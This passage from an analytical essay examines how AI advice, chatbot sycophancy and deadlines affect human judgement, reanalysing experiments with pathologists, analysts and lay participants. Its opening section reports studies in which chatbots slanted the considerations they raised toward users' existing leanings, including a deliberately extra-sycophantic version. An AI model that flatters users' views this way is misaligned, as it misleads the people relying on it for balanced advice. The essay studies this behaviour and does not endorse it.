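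The ordinary version was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the considerations it raised were supportive. Yet it narrowed the gap between the final choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, from 1.03 without a chat. The extra-sycophantic version, with 77% supportive considerations, narrowed it by only 0.03, which could be chance. So people responded to the slant, but even the stronger slant did not widen the gap.

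Both findings can be true because slanted advice can still lie between two opposing opinions. Suppose one analyst thinks a depot holds 40 vehicles and another thinks it holds 60. The chatbot's unslanted estimate is 50, but it shifts the figure by four towards each user's view, so the first gets 46 and the second gets 54. If each analyst moves halfway to the advice, they end at 43 and 57, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 14. With a shift of eight, the advice is 42 and 58, the analysts end at 41 and 59, and the gap shrinks only to 18. They would move apart only if the chatbot gave figures more extreme than their own.

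Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also expect some slant and correct for it. An analyst who expects a shift of four would read 46 as 50 and move to 45 instead of 43. As evidence, they found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and in the depot example the analysts converge without correcting for anything. The experiment therefore does not establish that people correct for sycophancy.

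There is better evidence that the chatbot gave people useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. This may explain why the results differ from those of the 2-4-6 experiment, where a chatbot that picked triples to fit a guess left out the examples that could have corrected the guess.

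Some of the convergence may be an artefact, because random mistakes pull extreme choices towards the middle and three of the tasks offered only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with participants' certainty about them, the estimated convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

Most specialists had expected a different result. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people's views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but about three quarters did so less than the ordinary version in the experiment, so an unusually restrained chatbot does not explain why the prediction was wrong. Sycophancy had shown no upward trend since 2024.

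The gap can narrow on average while a few people still go badly wrong, and Chandra and colleagues counted such cases. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also exchanged only about nine messages with the chatbot per decision, about leanings they had formed minutes earlier. An analyst who has already defended her view in a meeting may be less likely to change it.

### Analysts and deadlines

None of these experiments tested professional analysts. *Before the Action* (2026) is on a similar subject. It tested how well 15 models generated hypotheses in 988 cases, in one mode with the help of techniques from intelligence analysis. But it tested the models alone, without analysts who might lead them towards a favoured answer about a vehicle or a ship's cargo.

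None of the experiments varied a deadline, either. Conlon and Schwardmann capped every chat at four minutes, and 87% of chats ended before that. Convergence was no greater in longer chats, but participants decided for themselves when to stop, so this is weak evidence about what happens when someone else cuts a chat short.

A deadline would plausibly make each agreeable reply more influential. A hurried analyst is more likely to ask one question that assumes her hypothesis, and to stop when the reply supports it, than to ask for the case against. However, a deadline also leaves time for fewer rounds, so false certainty has less opportunity to build up. If this conjecture is right, the main danger for an analyst with two hundred images waiting is a single agreeable reply that she never checks, while false certainty is more likely to build up over many rounds when she has time to keep asking.

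## What a deadline does to the use of advice

A deadline could push an analyst towards the software's answer or back towards her own. People who start from one answer and adjust it as they think tend to stop adjusting too early, which psychologists call anchoring. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that time pressure makes them stop even earlier. If the analyst sees the software's label before she looks at the photograph, she starts from the label. If she has already made up her mind when the label appears, she starts from her own view and may not have time to reconsider it. A deadline can also make her worse at reading photographs without favouring either answer.

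### A head start for one answer

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at z. The total tends to rise at an average rate v, because the evidence favours the correct answer, but random noise of size s also pushes it up and down. She gives the correct answer if the total reaches a, and the wrong answer if it reaches 0. Her chance of being correct is

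(1 − e^(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − e^(−2va/s²))

With no hunch and no advice, she starts halfway, at z = a/2. Under a deadline she settles for less evidence, so a is smaller. Suppose that v and s are both 1, that a is 2 when she has time and 1 when she is hurried, and that advice moves her starting point by 0.3 towards the recommended answer.

| | Chance of a correct answer with time (a = 2) | Chance when hurried (a = 1) |
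|---|---|---|
| No advice | 88% | 73% |
| Wrong advice | 77% | 38% |
| Right advice | 94% | 92% |

Wrong advice lowers her accuracy by 11 percentage points when she has time and by 35 when she is hurried, because hurrying leaves her with less evidence to offset the bad start. A wrong hunch of the same strength would lower it just as much. If her hunch and the AI both favour the wrong answer, and each moves her starting point by 0.3, she is right 56% of the time when she isn't hurried, but when she is hurried she starts beyond the limit for the wrong answer and gives it without looking at the photograph.

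Correct advice also helps her more under a deadline. If the AI is right 80% of the time, its advice raises her overall accuracy from 88% to 91% when she has time, and from 73% to 81% when she is hurried. Relying on the AI under a deadline can therefore be sensible, even though its mistakes do more harm then.

It can even be sensible to accept the software's label without looking at the evidence. In this example, the analyst stops gathering evidence once she is 88% sure, or 73% sure when hurried. Software that is right 80% of the time already puts her past the hurried threshold. The shift of 0.3 is cautious by comparison, since under Bayes' rule it is the right size for advice that is correct only about 65% of the time.

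A deadline has a different effect if advice changes how she reads the photograph instead of where she starts. Suppose wrong advice makes her misread some of the evidence, so that v falls from 1 to 0.5. Her accuracy then drops by 15 points when she has time (from 88% to 73%) but by only 11 when she is hurried (from 73% to 62%), because the misreadings have less time to add up. A deadline should therefore magnify the effect of a head start, but not necessarily the effect of biased reading of the kind that Rabin and Schrag modelled. This may be one reason time pressure weakened false confirmation among pathologists, a result that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

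In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Van Rossum (2025) fitted the drift-diffusion model to the choices of 74 people. They judged patterns resembling QR codes after receiving advice that came from an AI or a human and was right 60% or 80% of the time. The advice worked mainly by shifting the model's starting point, and overall the shift towards agreement was stronger under time pressure.

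Time pressure made people agree more with a human adviser only when the advice was highly accurate, and it did not increase their reliance on the more accurate AI. When people had enough time, they were biased against the AI that was right 60% of the time, and time pressure reduced this bias. Since that AI's advice was still better than a coin toss, the deadline reduced a mistake.

People may also demand more evidence before they accept an algorithm's advice. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants checked X-rays for fractures with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a person. They took longer over the algorithm's advice, even when the person was described as an expert radiologist, and higher evidence thresholds explained the extra time in the fitted model. In the drift-diffusion model, such caution reduces the effect of any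 initial bias toward one answer, but a deadline would probably remove some of that caution.

### When the AI answers first

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants practised on 15 students and heard that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more while seeing the AI's prediction, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction for eight of the 36.

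Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each percentage comes from only 94 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of an extra second ran from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On the other 28 students, for whom the AI was mostly right, participants disagreed about 10% of the time under every time limit. A head start would produce this pattern, since in the example above hurrying lowers accuracy by 2 points when the advice is right and by 39 when it is wrong.

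The experiment did not include a group without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from reliance and how much from having less time to study the students' records. Rastogi and colleagues' own formula helps separate the two. It resembles the one that Agarwal and colleagues applied to radiologists, but it also has an exponent for the evidence in the case itself:

new odds = (likelihood ratio of the evidence)^α × (likelihood ratio of the advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

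An unbiased person has exponents of 1. Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring on the AI as a β above 1 and confirmation bias as a γ above 1. But a deadline could lower only α, the weight a person gives to the evidence they examine themselves. Suppose an analyst's hunch puts the odds that a vehicle is a launcher at 2 to 1, the software's label doubles them, and a careful look at the photograph divides them by 9. She ends up at 4 to 9, a 31% chance of a launcher. If a hurried look has half the weight (α = 0.5), the photograph divides the odds by only 3, and she ends up at 4 to 3, or 57%. She now sides with her hunch and the software, although she gives neither more weight than before.

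Swaroop and colleagues did include people without AI. In their main experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they picked a medicine for a sick alien by applying rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Everyone worked for 20 minutes. Half also saw a countdown and a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could take longer. The scores give half credit for an inferior medicine. Overreliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

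| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI's answer shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The timers raised overreliance by 18 points among people who saw the AI's answer first, but they also made the AI more useful. This group outscored people without AI by 11 points when there were no timers and by 23 points when there were, because people without AI did much worse when hurried. With timers, the group also scored higher than the 70% the AI would have scored alone.

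In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people each worked both with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% without timers to 56% with them, which could be chance. Participants who had worked with timers stayed quick after the timers were removed, which would have hidden part of the effect. The same could have happened in other experiments that tested each person under both conditions, including Rastogi and colleagues'.

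Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe two experiments with automated aids. In one, by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people who accepted or rejected automated advice on assigning unmanned vehicles to missions detected fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. In the other, by Rieger and Manzey (2022), people inspected X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. They agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations, but time pressure affected their performance whether or not they had the aid. At least some of the harm from time pressure in luggage screening therefore comes from having less time to inspect the X-rays.

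### When people answer first

Time pressure can have the opposite effect when people have already answered. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time for two parts of a decision. Participants first studied a problem and gave an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. Less time for the first part did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and its effect depended on the task. Participants generally stuck to their initial answers, so less time for the final decision usually reduced reliance.

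Differences in thinking time may explain this. In the symptom-checker experiment, people took more than twice as long to decide when the AI's advice contradicted their view as when it agreed. A tight deadline would therefore cut short more decisions after disagreement than after agreement, leaving people less time to consider the advice that could correct them.

In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer could be short of time in both parts of the decision, including the initial puzzle. Under time pressure, overreliance rose by 8 points in this group, compared with 18 in the group that saw the AI's answer first. This suggests that forming an opinion first gives some protection, but the difference could be due to chance. Answering first also took longer under pressure, at 55 seconds per puzzle compared with 41. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026),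 pathologists put slightly more weight on AI advice under time pressure, 0.54 compared with 0.48.

A time limit may also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after they saw an AI's opinion. The AI was right about half of the reviews. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. On a third of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. On another third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

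Some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's opinion, either as highlighted words or as text written by ChatGPT. With either kind, the time limit made people less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and less likely to keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith think that hurried participants relied more on the AI, and one participant reported doing so. But heavier reliance would explain only the second change, because people who followed the AI more often would also have accepted more of its correct answers. In the statistical analysis, time pressure predicted lower accuracy but did not predict either measure of reliance.

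Participants used only about 20 of the 30 seconds on average, so they rushed more than the limit required. The threat of losing money made them spend 40% longer on their first answers, but their overall performance hardly changed.

Ten participants said they had come to rely on the AI after it agreed with their first few judgements. This can be reasonable for someone whose own answers are reliable, but people classify only about 55% of such reviews correctly. In the earlier example, where the system was equally likely to be good or poor, one agreement should raise the belief of someone with that accuracy that the system is good from 50% to only 52%. A rushed person who has seen the AI agree with her a few times may therefore trust it much more than she should.

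Neither of two studies of military decisions found that a deadline increased reliance. Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers act as drone operators and decide whether to attack, with 4 or 15 seconds per scenario. They report that only the type of scenario affected how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it and in 2% of those that clearly did not, which left little room for the time limit to change those rates. They attacked in 60% of the morally difficult scenarios. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers faced a similar task in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI support made them more likely to follow wrong recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect.

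The order of events may again be part of the reason. Salatino and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation only after participants had reviewed the scenario, and by then many may already have decided. Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions when they had AI support, and also when they had only 4 seconds.

*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a student thesis on risky financial decisions, also reports no significant effect of time limits on how often people took advice from ChatGPT or from another person. But the time limits always came in the second block of the experiment, after participants had practised, and practice may have offset the pressure.

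In these experiments, people under a deadline most clearly relied more on the AI when its answer was on the screen from the start, in tasks such as predicting exam results and solving logic puzzles. They relied more on their own opinion when the deadline cut short the time for reconsidering an answer. But most of the experiments differ in both their tasks and the order of events, so they can't show whether the task or the order matters more. Only Swaroop and colleagues compared both orders on the same task.

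### Deadlines of minutes and hours

An analyst writing a report has more than a few seconds and can choose which parts of the work to give to an AI. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded each developer's steps and estimated how many steps the same work would have needed without AI. If a job took six steps with AI and would have taken ten without it, the developer had offloaded (10 − 6)/10, or 40%, of the steps.

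Developers with one hour offloaded an average of 45%, compared with 31% for those with four hours. This is weak evidence that deadlines increase reliance, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that effect in order to test their measure. If the two groups had scored the same, the researchers would have had reason to doubt the measure. Offloading also differs from overreliance, since a developer with one hour has good reason to delegate more if she can still catch the AI's mistakes.

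*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task closer to an analyst's. Its 393 participants played the role of city council members who had to accept or reject a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some unreliable or irrelevant, and write an essay defending their decision. Depending on their group, they could use a GPT-4o chatbot throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all.

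With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who received it in the last third. The scores were 3.80 for access in the first third, 3.49 for access throughout, 2.75 for no chatbot and 1.86 for access in the last third. With 30 minutes, the order tended to reverse, and people who worked alone at first or throughout averaged about 5.8, while those with early or constant access averaged 4.5 to 4.7. The value of advice under a deadline therefore also depended on whether it came early enough to use.

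Zhi and colleagues also counted how many more arguments each essay contained for one side than for the other, and they call this difference "myside bias". It measures only how one-sided an essay is, and people can write a one-sided essay after weighing both sides fairly.

| Access to the chatbot | Arguments (10 minutes) | Surplus on one side (10 minutes) | Arguments (30 minutes) | Surplus on one side (30 minutes) |
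|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 2.49 | 5.12 | 4.41 |
| First third | 3.72 | 3.13 | 4.56 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.26 | 2.63 | 4.42 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 2.58 | 2.03 | 5.25 | 3.42 |

Among people without a chatbot, the surplus was much smaller with 10 minutes than with 30. Zhi and colleagues suggest that long independent thinking can entrench one-sided reasoning, but people with 10 minutes also wrote fewer arguments. Their average surplus was 82% of their average number of arguments, compared with 86% for people with 30 minutes, so their essays were almost equally one-sided. In another study of work without AI, Salman and colleagues found that time pressure made no significant difference to confirmation bias among software testers.

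The clearest exception in the table is the group that worked alone for 20 minutes and then had the chatbot for the last 10. Their surplus was only 65% of their arguments. Eight of these 48 people had argued only against the company's offer before they opened the chatbot, and then added an average of about two arguments for the offer. In the 10-minute version, people had the chatbot for just over three minutes at the end and added an average of 0.68 arguments of any kind. Many said they couldn't use it effectively in that time.

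## The pathology experiment on confirmation bias and time pressure

Few experiments with deadlines have compared advice that matches people's opinions with advice that differs from them. Rosbach and colleagues did so with working pathologists and a real AI model, in an experiment they presented at CHI 2025, a human-computer interaction conference. They concluded that the AI's advice caused confirmation bias and that time pressure weakened it. Their evidence for the first conclusion is weak, and their test of the second can't distinguish weaker confirmation bias from a general rise in reliance on the AI.

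### Twenty images, estimated twice

Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Each test needs a minimum share of tumour DNA, so if the pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates for the same tissue vary widely.

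The experiment had 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. In the first round, they estimated the percentage on 20 images without AI help. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. This estimate came from a cell-detection model the team trained on breast cancer images. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and overestimated or underestimated the percentage on the others. The screen also showed an example of each cell type. Participants could choose to see coloured dots on the cells the model had detected.

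In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The software blurred the image after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended. Each person had the countdown on the same ten images in both rounds, so it affected both the first and final estimates.

### The reported results

Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation, so their main analysis included only cases where the final estimate was more than five percentage points from the truth. The first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate also had to err in the same direction. This left 216 of the 560 cases.

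They then measured how the distance between the final estimate and the AI's figure varied with the distance between the first estimate and the AI's figure. The slope was 0.61, so for every extra point between the first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate stayed another 0.61 points away from the AI's figure. The slope was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues interpreted the positive slope as a sign of confirmation bias and the lower slope under time pressure as a sign that the bias had weakened.

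People who gave all advice the same weight would also produce a positive slope, so the researchers estimated how strongly the final estimate followed the AI's figure and the first estimate. They did this separately for congruent advice (within 15 points of the first estimate) and incongruent advice (further away).

| | Congruent advice (78 cases) | Incongruent advice (139 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's figure (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
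| Weight of the first estimate (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Average reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Reliance here is the distance between the first and final estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's figure. It equals the weight on advice when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the AI's figure.

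Across all 560 cases, reliance rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005, one-tailed). Rosbach and colleagues suggested that automation bias had overshadowed confirmation bias, and that hurried experts accepted the AI's figure whether or not it matched their own view.

### What the slope measures

Suppose an expert gives the AI's figure a weight of w and her first estimate the remaining weight:

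final = w × AI + (1 − w) × first

Subtracting the AI's figure from both sides gives

final − AI = (1 − w) × (first − AI)

The size of the slope is therefore 1 − w. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the second difference, which would make the slope negative but not change its size.) An expert who gave every piece of advice a weight of 0.35 when she had time and 0.44 when she was hurried would produce exactly the reported drop in slope, from 0.65 to 0.56, without ever favouring congruent advice. An expert who ignored the AI altogether would have a slope of 1 and so appear the most biased.

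Confirmation bias would make w higher for advice close to the first estimate than for distant advice, but the slope depends very little on close advice. Suppose half of the AI's figures are 10 points from the first estimate and half are 30 points away, equally often above and below. Each case influences the slope in proportion to its squared distance, so the distant cases count nine times as much:

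slope = 0.1 × (1 − weight on close advice) + 0.9 × (1 − weight on distant advice)

Each row of the table below gives a slope of 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it.

| Effect of the timer on confirmation bias | Weights without the timer (close, distant) | Weights with the timer (close, distant) |
|---|---|---|
| There is none in either condition | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| It disappears | 0.53, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.44 |
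| It appears | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.80, 0.40 |

The separate weights for congruent and incongruent advice could show which row is right, but Rosbach and colleagues estimated them only for both time conditions combined, even in their appendix. The appendix does split the slope by the accuracy of the final estimate. The slope was 0.64 for moderate errors and 0.49 for the largest, but it was still 0.52 for estimates within five points of the truth, where little or no error remained for the AI to confirm.

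A later analysis of the same experiment is consistent with a general rise in reliance on the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* estimated the weights for all 560 cases, without selecting them by error. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the timer to 0.48 with it, while the first estimate's weight fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The 0.07 increase in the AI's weight is close to the 0.09 that the two slopes imply.

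The drop in the slope could also be due to chance. The two slopes have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, so if they are treated as independent, the difference of 0.09 has a standard error of about 0.064. If the timer had no effect, a difference at least as large as 0.09 would occur about 16% of the time.

### Whether there was a bias to weaken

The evidence for confirmation bias, setting time pressure aside, is also uncertain. The AI's weight was 0.17 higher for congruent advice, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.18. The estimate for congruent advice is imprecise because the expert's first estimate and the AI's were never more than 15 points apart in those cases. If an expert first estimated 60, the AI estimated 57 and her final estimate was 58, the first two figures are too close for the regression to estimate precisely how much weight she gave each.

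The selection criteria also differed between the two groups of cases. Both groups included only cases where the expert's first and final estimates were more than five points from the truth. For congruent advice, the AI also had to be wrong by more than five points in the same direction as the expert, whereas incongruent advice could be right.

This difference can create an apparent bias. Suppose the true percentage is 40 and the experts first say 60. The AI's estimate is either 50, which is congruent, or 40, which is incongruent. Half of the experts always move 20% of the way towards the AI's estimate, and the other half always move 80%. After congruent advice they end at 58 or 52, and both answers are wrong enough to stay in the analysis. After incongruent advice they end at 56 or 44, and the 44 drops out because it is nearly right. In the remaining cases, the average weight on the AI's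 estimate is 0.5 for congruent advice and 0.2 for incongruent advice, although no expert treated the two differently. Other combinations of errors distort the weights in other ways, so the net effect on the published figures is unknown.

Experts were more confident after congruent advice, but unbiased experts would be too. Experts and the AI may also agree more often on images that look easy. The experts rated their confidence in both rounds, so the team could have checked how much it rose after each kind of advice, but they compared only the second-round ratings.

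Confirmation bias may show up in people's confidence rather than in the weight they give to advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reported six judge-advisor experiments. People gave less weight to advice that was very far from their initial estimate and to advice that was very close to it, in the latter case because they often kept their own figure. But the closer the advice was, the more confident they became. If an AI confirms an expert's wrong estimate, she might therefore leave it unchanged, which would count as low reliance, but feel surer of it.

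### A second look after two weeks

In the usual judge-advisor design, people revise an answer they have just given, but the pathologists made a new estimate two weeks later, with the AI's figure already on the screen. Some had probably forgotten their first estimates and no longer held an opinion for the AI to confirm. The gap prevented them from simply repeating a number they remembered, but it also made it hard to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of looking again.

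An expert who ignores the AI will still seem to follow it to some extent, because her second estimate differs from her first by chance and, like the AI's figure, tends to be near the truth. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points for the true percentages across images, 15 for the AI's errors, and 15 for the expert's errors without a timer and 18 with it. If all these errors are independent, including the expert's own errors in the two rounds, the regression gives the AI a weight of 0.42 without the timer and 0.49 with it.

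That is an extreme case, because experts probably repeat some of their errors. But the timer made the pathologists less accurate when they worked alone, raising their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. Noisier first estimates could therefore explain at least part of the apparent rise in reliance.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. The second look may also explain some of this difference, so it isn't clear evidence that experts judged well when to trust the AI. An expert whose first estimate was badly off will usually do better on a second look, which brings her closer to an accurate AI even if she ignores it.

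The experts probably made some use of the AI. Their average error with the AI was 11.7 points without the timer and 12.2 with the timer, improvements of 1.9 and 3.1 points. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since everyone used the AI in the second round and nobody repeated the task without it.

### Whether automation bias took over

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) looked for automation bias directly in a companion paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, and counted the cases where an expert was on the correct side of it when working alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing an AI figure that was also on the wrong side. There were 38, about 7% of all estimates made with the AI. In 29 other cases, an expert moved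 from the wrong side to the correct one after seeing a correct figure from the AI.

The experts made 19 of these errors under the timer and 19 without it. If time pressure had led them to accept the AI's figures uncritically, they should have made more under the timer. The errors were larger under the timer, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4, and the team concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with so few cases and such varied errors, a difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. Some of the 38 errors may not be due to the AI, since an expert who says 27% one week may well say 23% two weeks later.

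More reliance on the AI is not necessarily automation bias either. When a person's own estimates get worse, she should give more weight to advice. If her errors and the AI's are independent, the best weight for the AI is

w = (her error)² / [(her error)² + (the AI's error)²]

If the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as the experts' without the timer, the best weight on its advice would be 0.50 without the timer. With the timer, the experts' error was 15.3 points, and the best weight would be 0.56. Measured reliance also rose by 0.06, so the increase could be a sensible response to time pressure.

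### Ten seconds per image

The team based the time limit on their fastest pilot participant's average time per image. The limit may not have felt very stressful to people who estimate such percentages by eye every day. Average confidence with the AI was 3.65 without the timer and 3.63 with it, which gives little support to the team's suggestion that lower confidence made hurried experts rely on the AI.

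Experts had ten seconds to examine both the tissue and the AI's figure and example cells, so studying the AI's output left less time for the tissue. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting. The countdown gave experts no chance to save time on samples where the AI agreed with them, but such shortcuts may be the main way a deadline encourages confirmation bias at work.

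### Later experiments and a better design

Nobody appears to have repeated the pathology experiment, but others have studied parts of the question. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues varied whether an AI agreed with people but set no deadline. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and answered. They then saw the decision of a facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. The system improved their accuracy most when they had seen the photographs only briefly, and its mistakes lowered their accuracy under every time limit. An earlier version with easier photographs showed the same pattern, but the effects were small enough to be due to chance.

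Hua and colleagues did not test for confirmation bias, but participants reported their confidence in both answers and the data are public. Other researchers could therefore check whether the system's agreement raised confidence more after a two-second look than after a ten-second one. The system made only two mistakes per time limit, so each person had few chances to have a wrong answer confirmed.

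A study without a deadline is a better starting point for a new experiment. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, had 157 general practitioners estimate the cancer risk of 20 fictional patients. For each patient, the doctors gave an estimate, saw it alongside the figure from a real risk calculator, and entered a final estimate. They had to retype the number even if they kept it, so that nobody kept an estimate out of laziness.

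The doctors gave the calculator's advice an average weight of 0.54, and only slightly less when it was further from their own estimate. The weight varied widely, and they ignored the calculator in 29% of cases and adopted its figure completely in 27%. A deadline could therefore raise the average weight by making a few more people copy the AI, without changing how anyone else weighs advice. The doctors also gave a range around each estimate, which narrowed more when the calculator's figure was close to their own.

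To test confirmation bias under time pressure, researchers could add three things to this design. They could set the distance between the advice and the first estimate at random, so that close advice doesn't come mainly from easy cases. They could start the countdown only when the advice appears, so that first estimates are equally good in both time conditions. And they could ask some participants to estimate again without any advice, to measure how much estimates change by themselves. The analysis would include every case, whether the final estimate was right or wrong, and fit

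final − first = (w + b × close + t × hurried + c × close × hurried) × (AI − first)

where "close" and "hurried" are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. Here b is the extra weight that people give to close advice when they have time, t is the effect of the deadline on the weight given to distant advice, and c is the change in the extra weight under the deadline. Rosbach and colleagues' conclusion requires a positive b and a negative c, whereas a uniform rise in reliance means a positive t and a c of zero. The researchers should fit the same terms to the change in confidence.

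To have an 80% chance of detecting a c of 0.09, such an experiment would need about 3,500 cases, 16 times as many as the pathology experiment. In the pathology data, the difference between the two slopes had a standard error of 0.064. Since c is a difference between two such differences, each based on half of the cases, its standard error would be about 0.13 with the same number of cases. It would need to be about 0.032, a quarter of that. Pálfi and colleagues collected nearly that many cases, 3,140, from their 157 doctors.

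## From analyst to commander: errors in intelligence and targeting

In the experiments so far, the person who weighed the AI's advice also gave the final answer. Military analysts usually write for someone else. Suppose a commander wants to know whether there are missile launchers at a depot. An analyst asks a chatbot, drafts her findings and turns the draft into a report, and the commander decides whether to strike. He may never see the photographs or the chatbot's reply, so evidence against a launcher can affect his decision only if it is kept at every step.

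No experiment appears to have followed an AI-assisted judgement through all these steps. Researchers have studied how analysts without AI weigh evidence, and how civilians and cadets use AI advice when they have only seconds to identify an aircraft. Most public evidence about what happens between analyst and commander comes from incidents.

### Analysts without AI

In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would use to attack. The analysts worked in pairs and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three updates of 15 items each. In every update, three items supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

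The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen at first. Pairs who favoured different routes had seen the same balanced evidence, so they can't all have been right to grow more confident. The analysts usually recognised when an item contradicted their choice, but they gave it less weight than supporting items.

A small difference in how an analyst weighs supporting and contrary evidence adds up quickly. Suppose each update contains three items that should each double the odds on a route and three that should each halve them, so the update as a whole should leave the odds unchanged. If she doubles her odds for each supporting item but divides them by only 1.5 for each contrary one, each update multiplies her odds by (2/1.5)³, or about 2.4. If she was 60% sure at the start, she is 95% sure after three updates.

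Some analysts dismissed contrary evidence as enemy deception. An enemy might well stage a feint, but could also have staged the evidence for the route an analyst favours. Analysts who suspect deception only in the contrary evidence protect their first view.

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) looked more closely at how people discount evidence. The study appeared in a journal in 2008 with Lehner as first author. The 24 participants worked for a research and development company, and 12 had experience as intelligence analysts. They assessed three explanations for a 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed bags of gunpowder too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. They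 also rated how far each item supported or contradicted each one.

The more points participants gave an explanation after one round, the more strongly they rated the next round's evidence as supporting it (combined correlation 0.31). But only 14 of 984 ratings of relevant evidence pointed the opposite way from the researchers' ratings.

The participants therefore differed from the person in Rabin and Schrag's model, who misreads contrary evidence as support. Giving contrary evidence too little weight can also entrench a mistake, especially when the evidence is weak. Suppose each signal points to the truth with probability θ, and an analyst who leans towards the wrong hypothesis gives contrary signals only a share w of their proper weight. Further evidence tends to strengthen her mistake if

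w < (1 − θ)/θ

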